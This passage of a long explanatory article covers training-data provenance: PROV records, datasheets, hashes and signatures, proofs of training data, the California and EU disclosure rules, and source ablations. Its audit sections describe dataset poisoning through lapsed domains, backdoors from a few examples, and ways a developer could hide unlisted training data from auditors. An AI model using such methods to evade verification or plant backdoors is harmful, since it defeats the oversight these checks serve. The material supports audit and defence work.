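Suppose a reviewer finds that the English paragraph gives the dose as 5 ml. The record leads back through the translation to "ex:kept", where the Danish text has "0,5 ml", with a comma as the decimal mark. The program must have dropped the "0,", so the lab can look for other paragraphs that "ex:mt2" translated. If the Danish text had also been wrong, the record would have led to the agency. But the reviewer can compare the versions only if the lab kept them, because the record contains their names and not their text.

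Gil and Miles use a similar example, in which a blogger traces an error in a crime chart through the company that drew it to a government dataset that is missing one postal area. The agency issues a corrected dataset, which PROV treats as a new entity marked as a revision of the old one, so anyone using the data can see which version they have. The agency can work out from the timestamps that a month passed between the wrong chart and the corrected one. PROV treats web pages the same way, with the page as one entity and each saved version as a separate one.

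PROV does not require a record to be complete. In the primer's example, the newspaper leaves out its editing process and the chart company leaves out its software. The lab could also omit the translation step, and the file would still be valid. A record can have its own provenance record showing who wrote it, but this does not establish whether the first record is accurate, which has to be tested separately.

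Detailed records take a lot of space. The example takes 29 lines, of which about half would be the same for every paragraph in the batch and 14 are specific to this one. At 14 lines each, the 9.7 billion documents that remained in Olmo 3's web data after deduplication would need about 136 billion lines. Records can grow even faster when outputs depend on many inputs. *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows* (Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in systems that process continuous streams of data, detailed provenance records can grow faster than the data itself. A more compact approach is to describe each processing run once and store only an address, a crawl date and the run numbers with each document.

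### Documents written for people

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, in which a dataset's creators answer questions about it in prose. The questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and how they distribute and maintain it. For language data, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a similar document that also describes the speakers and the annotators.

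Prose can hold information that is hard to express as links between entities. For example, a PROV record could show that 40 people labelled a set of medical answers. A datasheet could add that they were first-year students and that the dataset's creators asked them to choose the answer that sounded most helpful. These details are more useful for judging the labels' reliability than a precise timestamp.

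Datasheets take time to write and have to be read one by one, so a developer who trains on 300 datasets would have 300 documents to combine. Many datasets also have no datasheet. Mahari and colleagues report that datasheets were becoming less common, partly because tracing so many sources is laborious and partly because naming them invites copyright claims.

The Initiative's answer was the Data Provenance Card, a kind of bibliography that software generates from the audit's database. Cards are easy to search, and when someone merges two collections, they can merge the cards too. The details stay in the original documentation, which the card links to.

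| Record | What it captures | Who fills it in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, contents, collection method, suitable uses | The dataset's creators | Writing and reading time |
| Data Provenance Card | Sources, creators, licences, languages and tasks of many datasets | Software, from data that annotators compiled | The audit behind it |
| PROV record | Each version, processing step and responsible party | Usually the processing software | Storage, and changes to the software |

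A lab could combine these records by having its software log every step and asking people only for what software cannot observe, such as the instructions annotators received. Logging during processing also takes much less work than reconstructing the steps later, when the people who made the choices may have left.

### Models with a complete record

Software developers already publish bills of materials, which list a program's components and their origins and licences. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI models. Jewitt and colleagues point out that such formats depend on somebody having reliable information to put in them.

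Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project, applies the same idea to training data. The Apache Software Foundation announced in August 2026 that Sourcelume had become a top-level project (*The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects*). The software builds on existing standards for describing datasets and adds tools for signing and publishing the descriptions.

*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes two types of record. One covers a dataset's origin, its licence and who has handled it. The other lists the datasets used to train a model, with the number of tokens from each and its share of the total. Developers can mark their disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. Nierbeck and Goodyear think even an open refusal to disclose is worth publishing. Some disclosure laws may make such refusals harder.

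Sourcelume gives each record a permanent identifier and a standard format so that other people can find and check it, but it does not judge whether the record is true. Its developers tried the dataset record on the training data of Mimir, the small model built from 161 datasets. They checked the entries against tables in Mimir's report, which can catch copying errors but not errors in the report itself.

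The project demonstrates the model record with a sample that trains what its developers call a tiny model. Kimi K2, a leading open-weight model of 2025, has one trillion parameters, according to Hohensinner and colleagues. Extending the method to models of that size would take more than extra computing power, because developers would also need to know where their data came from. The Initiative's audit shows that the origins of datasets are often unclear, so a developer could list every dataset and still trace some of the data only to "undisclosed web pages". This limits Nierbeck and Goodyear's claim that developers know exactly what they trained on.

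### How records go wrong

Repackaging causes many of the gaps in provenance records. Someone merges several datasets into a collection, someone else takes part of that collection, and each cites only the data they used directly. Mahari and colleagues found that people who repackage data also often replace its licence with a stricter or looser one. Two fine-tuning sets with different names and creators may both come from the same Wikipedia questions, and a developer could mistake them for independent sources.

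Links between models and their datasets also break. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 dataset names from model descriptions on Hugging Face and could not match 2,321 of them, or 19%, to a dataset there. Many names were incomplete, for example because they left out the organisation that published the dataset. They could link only 39,942 of 152,246 models, about a quarter, to any training dataset. Hohensinner and colleagues note that people edit datasets and older versions can disappear, so even a working link may lead to the wrong text. Keeping a copy of the dataset is safest where the licence allows it. For images, a developer can also embed the record in the file, which makes it harder to separate from the picture.

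Many records are too coarse for judging reliability. A record that describes C4 as a single dataset covers text from 15.9 million web domains, and one that does the same for Dolma covers 45.2 million. Recording each document's domain is a big improvement but not enough for sites where anyone can post. Longpre and colleagues found that the largest domains are more likely than others to consist mainly of user content. A developer would probably vet these domains first, but a single rating suits them badly. For a forum, a useful record would identify the individual post and its author, or at least the section of the site. Some of this information is lost when a crawler saves only the page's main text, and recovering it later from a trained model's output is much harder than recording it during collection.

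Auditors have most closely studied the fields that concern rights, which are a poor guide to whether the data is true. The same licence covers every Wikipedia article, accurate or not. A site's robots.txt file shows whether its owner objects to crawlers, and a careful newspaper may block them while a site full of invented health advice lets them in. Of the fields in the 2024 audit, a site's purpose and its share of user content come closest to indicating reliability, but the annotators did not check whether anything on the sites was correct.

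Filtering data by rights can still change a model's reliability, because it changes the mix of sources. In the 2023 audit, models had written 45.5% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, compared with 12.8% of those open to commercial use. A company that removed the restricted datasets would also remove much of its synthetic data, including any errors or useful examples in that data.

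## Checking that a record is true

A provenance record can be complete and still be false. Suppose a lab states that it trained a model on a list of files, including a vaccine page it downloaded from a Danish health agency in May 2024. An auditor would need separate evidence that the page came from the agency, that the lab's copy has not changed since May, and that the lab trained the model on the listed files and nothing else. Cryptography can show whether a file has changed and often who signed it, but there is still no practical way to prove what data a large model was trained on.

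### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, that identifies the file. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, which software displays as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file gives a hash that looks unrelated. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Two files could share a SHA-256 hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair.

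For a dataset, the check works like this:

1. The publisher computes the hash of each file when collecting it and lists the hash beside the file's address.
2. A user downloads the file and computes its hash again.
3. If the two hashes differ, the user discards the file.

The publisher can cover a whole dataset with one hash by hashing the files' hashes in pairs and repeating this with the results until one remains. Checking one file out of a billion then takes only about 30 other hashes.

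Extracting the text from a page or translating it also changes the hash, so a lab needs a new hash after every processing step. Matching hashes could show that the lab has kept both the Danish page and its English translation intact, but not that the English text was translated from the Danish page.

### Web content that changes after listing

Hashes matter most for image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions. Their publishers leave out the images because storing and sharing them would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. A record that was accurate when the publisher wrote it may no longer describe what a user downloads from those addresses.

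Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how often the images at a dataset's web addresses change. They compared an original copy of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images from 2018, with a new download from the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as the original. In another dataset, LAION-400M, about 175 million of 408 million images had changed within roughly five months of release.

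Many such changes are harmless, because resizing or re-encoding a picture also changes its hash. The researchers looked for signs of deliberate tampering, meaning domains that had changed owner and served different images, and found no malicious case. One domain in Conceptual Captions had passed to a reseller that answered every image request with an advertisement. That may not be an attack, but it still pairs the advertisement with a caption written for another picture.

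After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of Conceptual Captions, its larger successor and four LAION datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, though users have to switch it on. But three large datasets that came out after the warning, including the image addresses released with RefinedWeb, had no such hashes.

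Publishing hashes does not help if nobody checks them. Two older collections of face images already had hashes, but for each collection, only one of the six most popular download scripts compared them with the files. The hashes also have to be computed from the images themselves. A version of LAION's data had hashes of the addresses and captions, which stay the same when the image at an address changes.

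Strict checking would also force a user of Conceptual Captions to discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images that are still online. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small visual changes, would save many of these, but someone can manipulate an image without changing its perceptual hash. A hash computed in 2023 for a list from 2018 also can't detect changes made in those five years, unless it was computed from a saved copy of the original file. Carlini and colleagues published backup hashes for the datasets where they had original or nearly original copies.

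### Signatures

A hash does not identify who made a file. For that, the Danish agency could sign its page:

1. The agency creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. It computes the page's hash and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. A user's software checks the signature against the page and the public key. The check fails if the page has changed or if a different secret key produced the signature.
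4. The user confirms that the public key belongs to the agency, usually through a certificate. This is a statement about who owns the key, signed by an organisation that the user's software already trusts.

Few web pages come with a signature on their content. A secure connection lets the crawler confirm that it has reached the right domain, but it leaves no proof that the lab could later show an auditor. A signature on a training file is more likely to come from whoever compiled the dataset than from the original publisher. It shows that they released this version, but the auditor has to trust them about where the contents came from.

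Website certificates are also weaker evidence of a source than they may seem, because they confirm who controls a domain now, which may not be who controlled it when a dataset's publisher listed it. Carlini and colleagues registered some lapsed domains and obtained valid certificates for them. A record that says only "example.org" can therefore refer to two unrelated owners.

A file with a matching hash or a valid signature can still contain false information. If a Wikipedia snapshot includes a false edit, its hash will still match as long as the file doesn't change. Someone has to read the content to find the error. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold back each snapshot and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that moderators would catch 90% of bad edits if given a day, compared with 50% if given five minutes.

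### Proving what a model learned from

A lab could sign and hash every file on its list and then train on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to catch this, called a proof of training data. The simplest check would be to repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Hardware also introduces small random differences, so even repeating the run on the same data would not give exactly the same parameters.

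In one scheme for checking a training record, the developer hands over the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. In the main test, researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments.

The auditor then makes four checks.

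**The random seed.** Training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. The developer has to compute the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins codes end to end, and r is a random number the developer picks. Changing one character in one example gives a new seed and a completely different order. A developer who trained on one dataset and reported another would therefore have to report an order that the model never followed.

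A model does slightly better on text it has just seen. To measure this, the auditor scores a training document by subtracting the model's loss on it from the model's average loss on unseen text, where loss is the −log p measure that training lowers. Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.2, and the loss on a document in segment 7 falls from 3.2 to 3.0 by the end of that segment. The document's score then rises from 0 to 0.2. The average score for a sample of documents from the segment should peak at the checkpoint immediately after the segment and then fade. In the experiments, testing 1% of the data was enough to see this pattern.

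**Sudden jumps.** The auditor measures how far the parameters moved between neighbouring checkpoints and looks for segments where they moved unusually far.

To check a suspicious segment by retraining, the auditor starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the reported data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The new tests, which cover the seed and recent memory, cost about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Retraining segments costs extra.

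| What the developer does | What reveals it | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Joins two training runs and hides the data behind one of them | A jump in the parameters, and no memory of the segments before the join | Combinations with other tricks |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | No memory of the data for those segments | Fakes with some real training added, though this may cause a jump |
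| Lists data it never used | Too many examples that the model does not remember | Omission of a few examples |
| Trains on extra data it does not list | A jump in the parameters, or a mismatch after retraining | A modest amount of data in a few segments |

Unlisted data is the hardest to catch because the auditor cannot test the model's memory of documents nobody has mentioned. Retraining reveals the data only if the auditor retrains a segment that contains it. Suppose a developer adds data to nine of the 18 segments without causing a visible jump, and the auditor retrains three segments at random. The auditor has about a 90% chance of picking at least one altered segment. If the developer alters only two, the chance falls to 31%.

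Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect small additions to the training data, including copyright violations and backdoors. A few examples can be enough to create a backdoor, so an auditor could confirm almost all of a training list and still miss those examples. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because that data does not exist before training starts. This is a bigger gap now than in 2023 because developers use reinforcement learning heavily in the later stages of training chatbots and agents.

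### Where proofs stand in 2026

In Choi and colleagues' method, the auditor sees everything, including trade secrets. Much recent work tries to avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the dataset, a code that, like a hash, fixes the data without disclosing it, and then proves that running a stated training procedure on the committed data produces the committed model.

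Proving how a model was trained is feasible for small models. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Neural networks are much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps would take more than six months, and each step of a large language model involves far more computation.

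Researchers have responded by proving only part of the training process. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that changes a small part of a model. Its proof fails verification if the developer swaps in a forbidden example or skips an update, but it does not cover the data used to pretrain the original model.

Liang and colleagues' system checks a finished model's performance rather than its training. The developer commits to the model's parameters, an auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the parameters are fixed first, the developer cannot adjust the model to the test. For the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters, producing the proof takes 131 seconds and checking it takes less than half a second. An unusually low loss on a particular text suggests that the model saw it in training,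 but the proof mainly concerns what the model can do, so a developer could pass while keeping the entire training list secret.

Even a perfect proof of training would start from a dataset the developer had committed to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes cases where the developer forges that dataset or chooses it freely, and says this is consistent with earlier work. An auditor would still need hashes and signatures to link the dataset to its sources, and some other way to check whether those sources were right.

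### What the law requires

People outside a company rarely see checkpoints or training files. Disclosure laws, especially California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act, increasingly determine what they can see.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The act does not define "high-level", according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell, *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

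The EU has required companies to publish a summary of training content for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and its AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the rule took effect, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

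| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, the most-scraped web domains, and general descriptions of most other data |
| Size | Number of data points, as a range or estimate if necessary | One of three broad ranges for each type of data, such as text or images |
| Dates | When the developer collected and first used the data | When the developer scraped web data |
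| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Which models generated it, with some exceptions |
| Share of each source | Not among the 12 topics | Not required |
| Penalty | None in the act itself, but the state may use its unfair competition law | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The list of domains that the EU requires could be the most useful part of a company's disclosure for judging reliability. Large companies must name the top 10% of domains by content scraped, and small companies the top 5% or top 1,000. In the DCLM corpus, the top 2% of domains supply 65% of the data, so a list of the top 10% would cover most of a similar dataset. Readers could check the list for news sites, forums and known sources of false health advice.

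### What companies have published

Companies were slow to comply with the EU rule. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz) found only five summaries after an exhaustive search. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published a summary in the required form.

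Enforcement seems to have helped. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that appeared to need one. It grades each summary on how much it discloses and how useful it is to people who want to exercise their rights. The French company Pleias received an A+ on both for two of its models, and the Swiss open model Apertus received an A and an A+. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The graders cannot compare the summaries with the companies' actual data, so the grades don't show whether the summaries are accurate.

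In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab explained the low marks. Most companies mentioned Common Crawl without saying which snapshot they used, so readers could not look up which pages it contained. None named the websites they had crawled, although the form asks for this. Some left out the names of their crawlers, which site owners need to block them. Others wrote that they "may use" a certain filter, which leaves open whether they did.

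The California summaries are similarly vague. OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018. xAI's summary also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a commentary on Anthropic's summary, says the summary clearly fails to meet the spirit of the law. The commentary's author also thinks the law demands too much precision on minor points such as dates, but dates help show whether a source was out of date when the developer copied it.

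### Trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, is trying to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. In *xAI v. Bonta*, it argues that the act unconstitutionally compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Even a partial account of its sources, the company says, could show rivals what data to collect.

California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and see where biases might come from. It also says that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information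 ends. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November. The law remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to block it during the case, so it will not settle whether the law is constitutional.

The trade-secret objection is stronger for some details than others. Finding the exact blend of sources can take a lot of expensive experimentation, as it did for Olmo 3, whose developers trained many small test models. Naming the Common Crawl snapshot seems less likely to reveal anything valuable. The EU form similarly requires more detail about public datasets than about licensed ones, and doesn't require the blend. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the form leaves out too much. The organisation had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the EU settled for broad ranges.

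### Do summaries make companies accountable?

The European Commission expects summaries to help copyright holders enforce their rights, help researchers study a model's limits, and help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing might learn of a dataset and a collection period to check from even a vague summary, but neither law requires a searchable list of individual works.

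In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), Will Orr argues that more detail alone would not solve the problem, because a list of contents does not explain why a developer chose them or how anyone could contest the choice. For example, companies do not say how their crawlers find and prioritise pages, and research suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards makes a series of improvised decisions look orderly. He calls the summaries published so far "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

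Olmo 3 supports part of this argument. Repeating some documents and dropping others changed what the model learned without adding any sources. A summary in the EU's form could leave this out. But Orr's objection is a reason to ask for a record of decisions in addition to contents, since a reader who knew the filtering rules but not the websites could not judge the sources.

Neither law gives outsiders a way to verify what a company writes. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly and demand changes, but it does not check whether particular works were in the training data. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only hashes of its data and parameters, then supply the matching files on a secure computer cluster during an audit. This could protect trade secrets better than publication. A regulator could then at least tell whether the developer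 had altered its list after a dispute began.

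## How the choice of sources changes accuracy and robustness

An accurate provenance record shows where training data came from, but developers have to run experiments to learn what each source does to a model. In a source ablation, they train one model with a source and another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Surprisingly, these experiments have shown that a carefully edited source can be less useful than a messy one, and that adding correct data can make a model worse.

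### How to run a source ablation

A basic source ablation has four steps:

1. Fix the total amount of data and the training recipe.
2. Train one model on the full mix and another on the mix without the source, using more data from the other sources to fill the gap.
3. Test both models on data that resembles the training data and on unfamiliar data.
4. Repeat with several random seeds, because two runs on the same data can give different scores.

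*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) used this design on four streams of training data for a small language model. Each version of the training set had 30,000 examples, and the researchers trained on each with three seeds. Dropping any of three streams seemed to improve results on a safety test called BeaverTails, by 2.3, 3.8 and 1.1 percentage points, while dropping the fourth worsened them by 4.2 points. The standard errors, which show how much these averages vary by chance, were 2.0, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.9. With only three seeds, a difference must be about 4.3 times its standard error to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only the 4.2-point loss passes.

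The researchers also removed a stream that made up about 70% of the whole dataset, without replacing it, and every score on the main tests fell. Training for longer on the remaining data recovered the loss on some tests but not on others. A comparison with a fixed amount of data measures how useful a source is per example, whereas removing the source without replacing it also reflects how much data it supplies.

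Full-size ablations are too expensive for most language models, so developers run smaller ones. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, compared parts of a dataset by training four 1.5-billion-parameter models on 46 billion tokens each. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers tested each new source by training a small model on equal parts new data and the mixture from their last large run. They also looked for spikes in the training loss, which helped them find bad batches of data.

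### What can distort the result

Evaluators can mistake a source's topic for its quality. Adding a medical website will probably raise a model's score on medical questions even if the site is mediocre, so a fairer test of quality is to compare the site with another medical site.

Copies can hide a source's contribution. If forty other sites repost a newspaper's articles, removing the newspaper from the training data will change little. Similarly, when two sources contain similar information, removing either one has little effect while the other remains. Training a model on every combination of sources would reveal this, but 15 sources can form 32,767 combinations. Removing sources one at a time takes only 16 models per seed, including one trained on everything.

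Using the same training settings for every dataset can bias a comparison, because each dataset has its own best settings. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that small changes to the settings can reverse which dataset looks best. They argue that developers should look for the dataset that does best with settings tuned to it, as they would be in a full-size run. Tuning for every dataset takes a lot of compute, so they suggest training the small models with a lower learning rate instead, which makes each step change the parameters less. This made small tests much more reliable in experiments with 23 data recipes. A developer with enough compute to tune for every dataset could keep the comparison fair by giving each one the same amount of tuning.

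### Why CLIP was robust

The best-known experiments on sources concern CLIP, a kind of image model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns by matching each picture to its own caption. It can then classify a new picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

Image models before CLIP mostly learned from ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photos. Most of them lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of similar photos, while CLIP lost only about 6. People do equally well on both sets.

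A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on other tests too, so researchers compare models using a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the unfamiliar test, and β gives the accuracy that ordinary ImageNet models with the same acc₁ reach on the unfamiliar test. If models that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on the unfamiliar test, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the unfamiliar test has an effective robustness of 69 − 63 = 6 percentage points.

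CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of its robustness:

- **Amount of data.** Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
- **Learning from captions.** The researchers recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained some models on the captions and others on the class labels of the same photos, and found the two kinds about equally robust.
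- **Phrases used at test time.** In more than a hundred experiments, different wordings changed accuracy but did not explain the robustness.
- **The matching method.** Other models that learn by matching similar items, but trained only on ImageNet, had little or no effective robustness.
- **The mix of images.** Training on YFCC, a broader set of Flickr photos, did make models more robust.

Fang and colleagues also trained a model on YFCC's 15 million images with almost no use of the text. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and was about as robust as CLIP trained on the same data, which scored 37.9%. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its training images. But they compared only two sources, so they could not determine what made one better than the other.

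### Six sources, alone and mixed

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to six sources in *Quality Not Quantity*. They trained CLIP models on each and measured effective robustness on four tests: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R (art and other renditions of objects), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), and ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings).

| Dataset | Origin | Image-caption pairs | Where it did especially well |
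|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 million | None of the four tests |
| LAION | Common Crawl | 15.5 million | Renditions |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 million | Renditions |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 million | Unusual positions and settings |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million | None of the four tests |
| Shutterstock | Shutterstock | 15.5 million | Drawings and renditions |

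No source was best on every test, and on ImageNetV2 all six were about equally robust. Wikipedia's careful editing did not give it an advantage over sources with much less filtering. A caption that correctly names a politician in a photograph may be reliable, but it does little to help a model recognise a sketch of a broom.

The researchers then mixed sources. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had robustness between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Changing the proportions moved robustness smoothly between those two levels, and training on all 30 million pairs still gave an intermediate result. A model trained on all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on each test than a model trained on the best single source for that test.

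Nguyen and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear model with two classes, a mix of two sources can never produce more robustness than the better source alone. In this model, the robustness a source produces depends on its similarity to the unfamiliar test divided by its similarity to the familiar test. Mixing sources adds the numerators and denominators separately. If one source has 8/10 and another has 4/10, an equal mix has 12/20, or 0.6. A fraction formed this way always falls between the two original fractions.

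Averaging the predictions of models trained on single sources gave an accurate estimate of how robust a model trained on a mix of those sources would be, even though large neural networks are not linear. Developers can use this to test mixes with little compute before training on them.

Despite these results, a mix of sources may be safer than a single source for a general-purpose model. The best source for drawings was not the best for objects in unusual positions, and a mix can be fairly good at both. More data can also raise accuracy on every test, a gain that effective robustness deliberately excludes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones, instead of sampling equally from all of them.

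### What later work adds

Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training images, but not all variety helps. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) sorted LAION into natural photos and renditions such as drawings and paintings, then trained CLIP on three sets of about 57 million images each.

| Training images | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on renditions |
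|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photos, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Much of CLIP's apparent success on unfamiliar drawings therefore came from having seen drawings in training. The gap was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. An earlier study with the same lead author found that CLIP still did well after near-copies of the test images were removed from its training set, but that set still contained roughly 11 million renditions. Removing near-copies does not make a test unfamiliar if thousands of similar examples remain.

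This experiment also shows that mixing sources can be worthwhile. Replacing 13 million photos with renditions lowered the score on photos by less than one point and raised the score on renditions by 23. Photos helped with renditions too, since models trained on more photos needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score. The best overall mix was between equal parts and three to one, though the paper is inconsistent about whether photos or renditions should be in the majority.

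Other studies broadly support the view that a source's value depends on the test. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared LAION with WIT on separate visual factors, such as shape and texture, and neither was always better. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) tested three datasets of 1.4 billion pairs with two kinds of model. One of the datasets, DFN-1.4B, consistently did best as computing power increased, so some differences between datasets do persist at larger scales.

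*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) seems to support mixing data sources. Of four large CLIP models, one trained on two curated web datasets was among the best at handling changes in colour and brightness. But none of the four was trained on only one of those datasets, so the study cannot rule out that the mix made the model less robust than the better dataset alone would have.

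Later training can also undo the benefits of a good source. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), a model pretrained on 400 million LAION pairs fell from 42.6% to 9.2% average accuracy on unfamiliar tests after fine-tuning, while one pretrained on 100 million fell only from 38.6% to 28.6%. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) examined 55 models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some were much more robust than usual on sketches, but none gained more than 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, even with pretraining on up to 2 billion pairs. Developers should therefore repeat a source ablation after fine-tuning if people will use the fine-tuned model.

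### A better search model from less data

A similar effect appears in text search. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a collection of 15 datasets used to train search models. Each example contains a query, at least one passage that answers it, and other passages labelled irrelevant.

Researchers removed one dataset at a time and trained a model with 110 million parameters on the rest. They scored each model on BEIR, a group of search tests, using a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant results near the top. Removing a dataset called ELI5 raised the average score from 0.519 to 0.525. Removing eight datasets cut the training data from 1.6 million examples to 680,000 and raised the score from 0.519 to 0.529.

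The researchers did not hold the amount of data fixed, and the smaller set did better despite having fewer examples. But they chose the seven remaining datasets partly by their effect on BEIR, so some of the gain may come from fitting the collection to that benchmark. *ARHN* (2026) later used the same seven datasets because of this result, so it is not an independent test of the result.

The datasets with the most errors were not necessarily the ones to remove. MS MARCO, one of the seven, had wrongly labelled passages in more than half of its examples. Its annotators looked at only a few passages per query, and the training data treated other passages as irrelevant even when they answered the query.

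Thakur and colleagues used GPT-4o to find these mistakes in the remaining datasets and tried several ways of dealing with them. On seven tests unlike the training data, correcting the labels raised the average score from 0.425 to 0.445, while removing the affected examples lowered it slightly, to 0.423. A source ablation would not have revealed the benefit of correcting labels, because it only compares training with and without the whole source.

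### When the model learns to recognise the source

Adding a source can harm a model even if all the source's data is correct. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 doctors' notes to train a model that detects a disease. Hospital A's doctors use abbreviations, and 40% of their patients have the disease. Hospital B's doctors write full sentences, and 10% of their patients have it. At both hospitals, one phrase appears in the notes of 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it.

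The most accurate model for this data uses the writing style as well as the phrase. If a note from Hospital A contains the phrase, the patient has a 73% chance of being sick. At Hospital B, the chance is only 31%, because the disease is rarer there. The model therefore flags notes from Hospital A that contain the phrase, but flags no notes from Hospital B.

Now suppose a specialist clinic moves from Hospital A to Hospital B, and the hospitals' disease rates swap. The doctors' writing styles and the total number of sick patients stay the same.

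| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Sick patients missed before | Sick patients missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
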